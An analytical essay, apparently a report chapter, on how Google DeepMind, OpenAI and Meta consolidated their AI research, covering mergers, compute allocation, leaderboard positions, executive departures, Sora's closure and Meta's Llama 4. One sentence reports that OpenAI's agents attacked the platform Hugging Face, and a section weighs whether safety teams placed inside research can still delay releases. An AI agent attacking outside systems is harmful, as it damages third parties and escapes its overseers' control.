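One of the Latent Space interviewers told Dean that, according to a former OpenAI engineering chief who later worked at Google, OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project, while Google gave everyone a quota of compute. Dean said he somewhat agreed. In the May conversation, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, recalled that ten years earlier exploration had mattered more than how a team was organised, but that large models had since come to need many people working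 at once. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who helped lead Gemini, preferred one unified team to five small ones.

The case for merging Google Brain and DeepMind was better than most. Their language models were already so alike that dropping one line removed little variety. Text models and image-reading models such as Flamingo were more complementary, because the planned system needed the abilities of both. Still, having a second team was useful. The two laboratories were working on nearly the same problem when they trained PaLM and Chinchilla, but they chose very different amounts of text, and Google could learn from the difference.

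### A merger in stages

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He needed no outsider's consent. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis (2023) told staff that the laboratories would become "a single, focused unit" under his leadership, and that he expected faster work and simpler decisions. Jeff Dean gave up managing large teams and became Google's chief scientist. Work on Gemini had probably already begun, since Oriol Vinyals, who joined the project from DeepMind, dates its start to early 2023.

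A year later, in April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the remaining Google Research teams building large models would move into Google DeepMind. He wanted "compute-intensive model building in one place" and a single point of contact for product teams that needed models. Google Research kept computing systems, basic machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. It could still study new ways of learning, but it would no longer build general models.

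Pichai also moved the research division's responsible-AI teams to bring them closer to the people building the models. The move may help them catch problems sooner, but it also put them under the head of the unit whose work they examine.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), the Gemini app team joined Google DeepMind in October 2024. The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside developers use to build on the models, followed in January 2025. Before the second move, Hassabis had disagreed with Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, over how quickly to develop product features. The moves put the model, the consumer app and the developer tools in one organisation.

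In practice the merger was less complete. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that researchers kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both. Dean admitted that the eight-hour time difference made collaboration hard but thought the teams had coped well. In 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect to put Gemini into the company's products, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California. The Information, which interviewed nine current and former employees who had worked with him, called him the "indispensable fixer" for Google's models.

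### From first place to eighth

Almost two years after the merger, Google DeepMind took the lead on a capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a record 144.6 in March 2025, two points above OpenAI's o1, though the gap was within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days later.

Gemini 3 Pro did better in November 2025, with a score of 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It also came first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent company that tests models on science, mathematics, programming and tool use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* put its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at three points. Gemini 3 Pro also won 19 of 20 tests in Google's own comparison. OpenAI responded by declaring an internal "code red", as Google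 had done after ChatGPT. Google extended its lead early in 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the new model 57 points against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at less than half the cost.

Google then fell behind. At its developer conference in May 2026, it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it missed that date and another in July, and eventually dropped the model. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the head of Artificial Analysis said that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Google eighth or ninth.

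Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. According to two insiders cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a shortage of compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding without enough resources.

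These accounts of a setback are anonymous and may be too simple. In July 2025 Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and licensed its technology. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in categories including agent-based coding, in which a model carries out a programming job over many steps. It seems more likely that Google invested in coding but that its rivals invested more and kept improving through the spring.

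The merger had not ended the disagreements over what to build, and it made a wrong priority more damaging. Google no longer had a second laboratory that could use its own compute to pursue a different one, and it learned of its mistake from competitors' products.

### The contest over chips

Google had pooled its model builders, but they still had to compete with Google Cloud for TPUs. Google DeepMind needs the chips to train and run Gemini, and Google Cloud rents them to outside customers. In July 2026 Pichai told financial analysts that the company would keep building capacity to ease the shortage. One of Reuters' sources said leaders in the cloud division hoped that Kavukcuoglu's promotion the following month would reduce the tension.

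Anthropic, one of Gemini's main rivals, is among the biggest buyers of TPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20 percent of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. That share excludes the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents from Google Cloud and further rentals promised to Anthropic and Meta. The estimates come from their firm, which sells its forecasts to investors.

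If Google uses a fifth of its new TPUs to train Gemini, a share assumed only for illustration, then keeping Anthropic's fifth for Gemini as well would double the training compute and cut the reducible loss by 10 to 12 percent. If Gemini training already takes two fifths, the cut would be 6 to 7 percent. More chips would also allow more experiments and more reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, but Google would not have learned from extra chips alone that it needed to work harder on coding.

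Kurian explains the sales by calling Google a "platform company". The revenue figures support his case. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They forecast that by the end of 2027 Google Cloud will have annual revenue of more than $73 billion from outside AI customers and another $120 billion from selling TPUs. They conclude that Google has given up its long-term place at the frontier for short-term profit. A more charitable reading is that Google has hedged its bet on Gemini, since it will make money if Anthropic wins. The head of Artificial Analysis similarly told Nolan that Google could do well out of AI without having the best model.

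Google's chip sales reduce the concentration of capability by giving a second frontier developer the means to train its models, so more companies have strong systems than if Google had kept every chip. But the sales also leave that developer dependent on a competitor for its hardware.

### Gemini against the wider portfolio

Google co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to help with the company's AI work but held no executive title. At a meeting in April 2026, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of Claude Mythos, he urged hundreds of staff to move faster. According to The Indian Express, he also pressed key people to go "all in" on Gemini and steered resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

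Under Hassabis, Google DeepMind pursued more kinds of research than its rivals, and he passed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. When Heath interviewed him about Gemini 3, Hassabis was spending much of his time on world models, which simulate how a scene changes as things happen in it. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, thought this explained Hassabis's later change of role. In a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Shipper wrote that Google needed to catch up on coding, whereas Hassabis believed directions such as world models mattered more for his long-term goal.

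Each time Google assigned people and chips, it weighed Gemini against its other research. Staff under Dean, Vinyals and some other leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and that research used resources that Gemini lacked. Reuters had also reported that Hassabis resisted some projects that might have brought in revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

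The two sides were partly pursuing different goals. If Hassabis's goal was AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work), he was seeking the kind of large, uncertain advance for which Nelson recommended parallel projects. A company trying to win back programmers within months has a much clearer target. It has little use in that time for research that may produce results in ten years, however good.

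A company can also keep a research line by absorbing it into the flagship. Kavukcuoglu said Gemini Omni, which generates and edits video, came from training text understanding and video generation together, in the hope that progress in one would help the other. World models also continued as products after the change of leadership. In late 2026 Google released Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds that people can interact with in real time. It is harder to tell whether the more speculative research behind such products has kept its budget.

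Pichai changed the leadership on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and would continue to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research, the app and the developer teams. He became a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and Google DeepMind no longer had a chief executive. Dean and Vinyals left the company, which made Kavukcuoglu the only remaining Gemini co-lead. The next day, staff learned that several non-technical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

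Engineers who spoke to Nolan saw a loss of independence and a shift of power from London to California. Google disputed this and said that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The Chinese commentator 肖 (2026) wrote in *谷歌AI人事动荡* that Google had kept Hassabis's scientific authority but taken back control of the laboratory from him. That seems about right, although Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, so the new titles partly formalized existing practice.

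### Researchers who continued elsewhere

Dean, Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le left to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose written into its charter). They want to use AI to automatically solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. 肖 argues that Google DeepMind could do such research but no longer had much room for it, because its people and compute had to go to Gemini's most urgent weaknesses. However, Discovery Loop's aim overlaps with the self-improvement research that Brin was promoting inside Google, so the two efforts may not be very different.

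Google became Discovery Loop's cloud provider and a founding investor, and the two will collaborate on software for machine-learning research. This arrangement lets a line of research continue outside the flagship's budget. Google shares in any success, and outside investors would bear part of any loss. But because Google is both a shareholder and a supplier, Discovery Loop is less independent of Google than an ordinary competitor.

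David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had also left Google to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in its first (seed) funding round. Silver has argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human text, so his company's approach is more distinct than Discovery Loop's. Kan and colleagues describe Ineffable Intelligence as the pattern for Discovery Loop. In this pattern, leading researchers leave Google, raise money from outside investors and Google's own venture fund, and spend it on processors in Google's cloud. The $1.1 billion is huge for a seed round but only about half a percent of the $205 billion that Alphabet may spend on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. It is enough to pay for many experiments but not to compete for long with flagship models.

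Other researchers joined rivals. In a single week in June 2026, Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise among frontier developers, though they may just strengthen another company's flagship. Some people left for reasons other than research priorities. Employees told Nolan about exhaustion, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. One safety researcher resigned over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

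### SemiAnalysis's forecast and the Gemini 4 models

Two days after the leadership change, Kan and colleagues declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They rejected the best counterargument, that a new team might succeed where the old one had failed, because they blamed Google's slow and timid culture rather than particular people. They didn't expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline, and they thought Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would probably overtake Google by the end of the year.

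Google introduced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, about eight weeks later. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon, released in November, as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranks third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (61 points), second on the Vals Index, and first on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents. Outside companies run these tests, but Google chose which results to advertise. Artificial Analysis described Neon as a small gain over Carbon at about 17 percent lower cost per task.

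| Date | Google's best-placed model | Index | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Epoch | First | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Artificial Analysis | First | The Algorithmic Bridge |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Artificial Analysis | First | The Decoder |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Artificial Analysis | Eighth or ninth | Kan and colleagues |
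| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis | Third | Google |

Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time, so the rankings are more informative than the scores. They show that the forecast was badly wrong about whether Google was gaining or losing ground. Google ranked third overall and first in the kind of coding where it had supposedly fallen furthest behind, which makes it a frontier developer on any ordinary definition. Only two models ranked above Neon, so if Meta and SpaceXAI were both ahead of Google, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was.

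The narrower claim, that Google would never again have the best model, has held so far on these general indices. According to موريس in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview with Kavukcuoglu, Google's researchers put the SemiAnalysis report up at their desks as motivation and called for its withdrawal after Google regained the top of the rankings in November. The article doesn't name the rankings, but a return to the top fits the coding-agent index and not the general one. Even so, it was unreasonable in August to put Google's chance of leading again at zero. Google had led at least three times since March 2025, and it still had its chips, its money and most of its staff.

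The change of leadership doesn't fully explain the recovery. Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that his teams had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, around April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive and Dean and Vinyals were still helping to lead Gemini. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent acceleration to AI systems that help to develop their successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* adds that he credited Brin with bringing more focus. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements that would let an outsider separate the effects of these causes.

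### Did the merger help?

Nobody can know how Google would have performed if it had kept two laboratories. The rankings are poor evidence of the merger's effect, because the merged organisation produced the leads of 2025, the slump of 2026 and the recovery after it. They show only that a merged laboratory can reach first place and then lose it. Rankings also depend on competitors, so Google could have improved steadily through the summer of 2026 and still dropped several places.

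The merger also had no single date from which to measure its effects. Its main steps ran from April 2023 to January 2025, and senior people were still moving to one site in 2026. During this period, Google spent far more on computing, Brin came back, and reinforcement learning changed how every developer trained its models. Simply comparing results before and after April 2023 would attribute the effects of all these changes to the merger.

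Compute gives a more direct reason to think the merger helped. At fourfold growth a year, pre-training compute doubles every six months. If Google had kept splitting its budget evenly between two laboratories, each would have been about six months behind the merged laboratory in compute. That delay matters a great deal because a rival can take the lead in 16 days. This assumes that the merged laboratory puts the whole budget into one model, which it can't do with chips that Google Cloud has sold.

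The merger probably let Google build a competitive model for text, images and video sooner than either laboratory could have alone. There is much less evidence that it improved Google's choice of what to work on, and the trouble over coding suggests it did not. Google's internal records would help assess the merger more than another ranking would, especially records showing how the laboratories divided compute before 2023, which parts of Gemini came from each, and which experiments the merged organisation cancelled.

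Those cancelled experiments are the hardest loss to see from outside, since work that never happened has no benchmark score. If Ineffable Intelligence or Discovery Loop finds something important that Gemini's developers missed, that would be some evidence of the loss, although Alphabet would own part of any discovery made by Discovery Loop.

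## OpenAI's concentration on one model line and one application

OpenAI narrowed its research without merging with another laboratory. Founded in 2015, it soon had several lines of research. In 2019 its game-playing system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and its robotic hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Both projects used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, while other OpenAI researchers trained the early GPT language models on text. OpenAI retired the game-playing system that year and later closed the robotics team, a decision that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba disclosed in 2021. He explained that AI was advancing fastest where data were plentiful, and that robotics had too little.

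### GPT-5, several models behind a router

By the end of 2024 OpenAI had two lines of language models. GPT models such as GPT-4o answered immediately, while the o-series, which started with o1, reasoned before answering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised in February 2025 that GPT-5 would unite the two lines and that OpenAI would not release the next reasoning model, o3, separately. Two months later he changed the plan and OpenAI released o3 on its own, partly because uniting the lines had proved harder than expected.

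GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as "a unified system", though it consisted of several models. The gpt-5-main model succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions quickly, while gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3 and handled harder problems. Each also had a mini version, and outside developers could use an even smaller thinking model.

In ChatGPT, a router chose between the fast model and the thinking model based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. Developers using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API could call the thinking model directly.

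The two main models also performed differently. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly without web access and gpt-5-main answered 46 percent. In realistic ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking's rate of factual errors was 65 percent lower than o3's, and gpt-5-main's was 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI's safety tests found that gpt-5-main was worse than GPT-4o at avoiding some kinds of threatening and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual material to be of low severity. On the same tests, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. OpenAI had to test both models because a good safety result for one was weak evidence about the other.

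GPT-5 joined the two lines in one product, but not in a single set of parameters. OpenAI wrote that it planned to merge them into one set "in the near future". Seven months later, it was still releasing the reasoning model under its own name, as the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows. That model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks built on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model from a third line.

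### Computing credits and "side quests"

Research at OpenAI was bottom-up in that researchers proposed projects and then asked for the resources to try them. Senior leaders allocated computing credits, so they could end a line of research by refusing a request. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* retells another publication's interviews with ten current and former employees, who said leaders often turned down teams outside the core language-model work or gave them too little compute to test an idea properly. A small grant can do as much damage as a refusal because an approach that does best at scale may look worse than its rivals in a small test, as in the ScaleRL experiments.

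Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning, wanted to pursue continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new information without forgetting what it already knows. According to people close to him, he asked for more compute several times and didn't get it. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought the existing language-model design was more promising. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years.

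Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied to such complaints that foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts can be true, because research on better language models also counts as foundational, while Tworek wanted compute for a research direction independent of the main model line.

The company's priorities also changed quickly. Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 put ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation first, and set aside work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, was telling staff to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. Anthropic was winning those customers. By then, OpenAI was again testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

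Thubron's *OpenAI is building a desktop superapp that combines ChatGPT, Atlas, and Codex* quotes a public post in which Simo defended the change. "Companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus; both are critical," she wrote. She added that when a new bet starts to work, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex had, a company should double down on it. This resembles the advice to run several projects until the best one is clear. But it also shows the value of exploration, since OpenAI could double down on Codex only because it had funded a coding agent alongside the chatbot.

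### The end of Sora

Sora, a video generator, was the most visible product OpenAI cut. OpenAI had previewed it in February 2024 and turned it into a social app in September 2025, with a new model that the company compared to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and end outside developers' access to the model. It also dropped a plan to add video generation to ChatGPT.

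*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for Sora's users and losses. Axios's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* cites the news site TechCrunch on downloads. The technology writer Michael Parekh's *OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics* cites a much higher cost estimate from the newsletter Implicator AI and a revenue figure from Appfigures, which tracks app sales.

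| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users at the peak | About 1 million | *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
| Daily users later | Less than half the peak | *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
| Change in downloads by January 2026 | Down 45 percent | Axios, citing TechCrunch |
| Loss | About $1 million a day | *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
| Compute cost | About $15 million a day | Parekh, citing Implicator AI |
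| In-app purchases over the app's lifetime | About $2.1 million | Parekh, citing Appfigures |

The two cost figures are hard to reconcile. If Sora cost $15 million a day and lost only $1 million, it must have brought in $14 million a day, or over $5 billion a year. In-app purchases came nowhere near that. OpenAI could credit Sora with part of its income from ChatGPT subscriptions, which included access to the video model, but $5 billion would have been about a fifth of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The higher estimate may apply only to the weeks of heaviest use, or it may be wrong. Even the lower figure implies a loss of more than $2 a day for each daily user once the audience had halved.

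OpenAI briefly explained Sora's closure in a statement to The Verge, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood cited focus and growing demand for compute. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that closing Sora would free computing resources to run OpenAI's next major model, codenamed Spud. Parekh quotes the memo from The Information's report.

Axios inferred that OpenAI also wanted to look leaner before going public and to shed the copyright and safety risks of a video app. Both motives are plausible. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and the estates of dead celebrities had complained. But Axios's inference is weaker evidence than the memo, and the shortage of compute would have been a sufficient reason on its own.

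The processors freed from Sora let OpenAI run its Spud model for more customers. They could not improve Spud's pre-training, which had already finished when Altman wrote the memo. Separately, OpenAI saved resources for future training by rejecting the Sora team's proposal for a new video model for ChatGPT, which it considered too expensive.

OpenAI's retreat from Sora did limited harm to the field as a whole, since Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI gave up a deal under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion, though no money had changed hands. Developers who had built products on Sora had until 24 September to find another supplier.

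### ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one application

Simo also thought OpenAI was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", as she wrote in a memo quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI is making an all-in-one 'superapp'*. She planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the web browser Atlas in one desktop application. MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that, according to a spokeswoman, the application would also help the research division concentrate on improving one central product.

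On 9 July 2026 OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. It announced the change in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), along with ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a task across a user's files and programs. More than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. A model that can edit a program over many steps can also prepare a spreadsheet or a slide deck, so the two products had begun to do the same job.

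OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, then scheduled it to stop working on 9 August and built a browser into ChatGPT instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation rather than a retreat from browsing. That seems right, because OpenAI kept and extended Atlas's main function.

The single application still has three parts, Chat, Work and Codex, and developers can set Codex to open first. OpenAI also kept the old desktop program available as ChatGPT Classic. The company simplified what it had to build and maintain more than it standardized how people work.

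### OpenAI for Science and the departures

OpenAI for Science, led by Kevin Weil, built AI tools for scientists. In April 2026 OpenAI divided the group among other research teams and moved its writing tool, Prism, and the tool's team into Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. The researchers could keep working on scientific problems, and general models may well be the best tools for many of those problems. But OpenAI no longer had an executive whose main job was to argue for science when leaders allocated compute.

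Weil announced his departure on 17 April. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, who oversaw applications for businesses, left on the same day. By August, Business Insider had counted twelve executives who had left that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats this count. The count is a poor measure of researchers' objections to the strategy. Simo, who had done most to promote the consolidation, gave up her post in July because of a chronic illness. Tworek's departure is much clearer evidence of an objection, because he left after a dispute over compute for a particular line of research.

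### Safety and security inside the main effort

On the day OpenAI announced the end of Sora, Altman gave up direct oversight of its safety and security teams to spend more time raising money and building data centres. The safety team moved to the research organisation under Chen, and the security team moved to the "scaling" organisation under Greg Brockman, the company's president.

In July, OpenAI tied safety more closely to research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety and reports to Chen. The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of the month OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

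OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team. The two accounts agree on much of the substance, since in both, separate senior people handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these leaders, along with one for AI self-improvement, all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, one person still oversees all three areas, though the arrangement is looser than a single team with its own head.

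Chen argued for integration in a memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also pointed out that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. A team that first sees a model just before launch has little time to find a problem and almost none to fix it. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, because its members don't build the models.

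Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a release, because its head answers to an executive whose organisation must also deliver the next model. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint objects mainly to the reporting lines and thinks the number of safety leaders who have left matters much less.

OpenAI's history supports some of this worry. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its compute to a team called Superalignment, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. In May 2024, after the team's two leaders quit, OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Without a reserved share of compute, safety researchers inside the research organisation have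 to compete with the flagship for credits.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of work. Some safety work changes the model itself. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored how often answers flattered the user and used the score as a reward in training. It also trained the models to give safe partial answers to risky questions instead of simply refusing. Nobody can do this work well from outside the training effort. Other safety work involves judging a finished model. OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Such a judgement requires the developer to spend time and money, so it is safer to leave it to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. OpenAI could integrate the first kind of work and keep the second outside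 Chen's organisation.

In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's cyber capabilities might have reached the level the company calls critical. Restraint was therefore still possible under the new structure, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the company was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. A slowdown at a quieter time, over a risk that outsiders hadn't already noticed, would be better evidence of restraint.

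### How far OpenAI narrowed

Some of the work that OpenAI seemed to drop continued in another form. Sora's researchers moved to world models, mainly for use in robotics. Hassabis was also pursuing world models at Google. Peebles told colleagues that the prize was "automating the physical economy". OpenAI had been hiring for a new robotics team since early 2025, about four years after it disclosed that it had closed the first. A good simulator could let robots practise in generated worlds, which could ease the shortage of data that Zaremba had blamed for the closure. The Rubik's Cube hand had also learned in simulation, but engineers had programmed that simulator.

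This is evidence that OpenAI kept an independent line of research, but Peebles left less than a month after the change. A research effort can stay on the organisation chart with too little compute to make progress, as the employees' complaints about credits suggest. The budget for world simulation would show how committed OpenAI is to it.

OpenAI's models also have more than one name again. The company released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and also sells models called Sol. In November it released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adjusted for everyday conversation in the Chat part of ChatGPT, so it was still adapting models to particular uses more than a year after GPT-5. But different names are weak evidence of separate research lines, because a developer can turn one expensive training run into several products by training copies further, or by teaching a smaller model to imitate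 a larger one, as DeepSeek did with R1.

OpenAI's commercial results are good, but they don't show whether narrowing its focus caused them. In August OpenAI told shareholders that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from ChatGPT. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts OpenAI's total annualised revenue at about $40 billion, more than 66 percent higher than at the end of 2025, though still below Anthropic's. Codex was already growing when Simo made it a priority, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

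By December 2026 OpenAI was adding features again, giving more subscribers access to "dots", assistants that act without waiting for a request. Dots resemble Pulse, the assistant OpenAI had set aside during its code red a year earlier, but this time they are part of ChatGPT.

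## Meta's laboratories and the move from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta used to publish the weights of its main language models, while Google and OpenAI kept theirs secret. In 2025, after one of Meta's open models disappointed, the company brought its AI teams under a new leader, and in April 2026 it withheld the weights of its next main model. Outsiders therefore had more to lose from consolidation at Meta than at the other two companies. Meta has since published some weights again.

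### FAIR, the Llama group and published weights

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded Facebook AI Research in 2013. Its researchers largely chose their own subjects, published their results and gave away their code. They created PyTorch, the software most laboratories now use to build neural networks, and the first Llama language model, released in February 2023. The laboratory is now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR).

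That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a product group for generative AI, which took over Llama and built versions 2, 3 and 4. FAIR continued its work on computer vision, translation and other long-term research.

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers. From Llama 2 onwards, most companies could also use the weights commercially for free, though the largest competitors needed Meta's permission. Meta did not release the training data, but access to the weights was enough for outsiders to do substantial work. DeepSeek, for instance, trained two Llama models to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

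### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and many people considered it a dud, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Llama 4 Maverick had ranked second on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later came 32nd. Kahn adds that Meta admitted using such unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. This remains an allegation, and a Meta executive flatly denied it at the time, according to Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

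Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, explained the failure in a July 2026 interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said a developer normally has some people building the current model, others improving it step by step, and a third group "pathfinding entirely new strategies". Meta had used up all the ideas it was developing for later models to make Llama 3 as good as possible, and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it started building Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which the network uses only some of its parameters for each token.

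Bosworth was describing the risk that Nelson had warned of, in a company that had put everything into its main project. His account is somewhat convenient, since it makes the failure of Llama 4 a side effect of Llama 3's success. It is also incomplete, because Meta still had FAIR, a laboratory for exploratory research, and this evidently didn't guarantee that the Llama group would get the new methods it needed. A separate research line helps the flagship only if its researchers work on the right problems and their results reach the people training the main model.

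### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. As in a licence-and-hire deal, Meta got the person it wanted without buying the whole company. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and they offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of Meta's shareholder votes, so no other investor could have stopped the plan.

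In August 2025 Wang divided the unit into four parts:

| Part | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training the largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turning models into products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Computing systems and research tools |

Wang told staff that FAIR's ideas would now go into TBD Lab's large training runs. This was a sensible answer to the Llama 4 problem, but it changed FAIR's purpose from pursuing mostly its own questions to supplying ideas for a flagship model.

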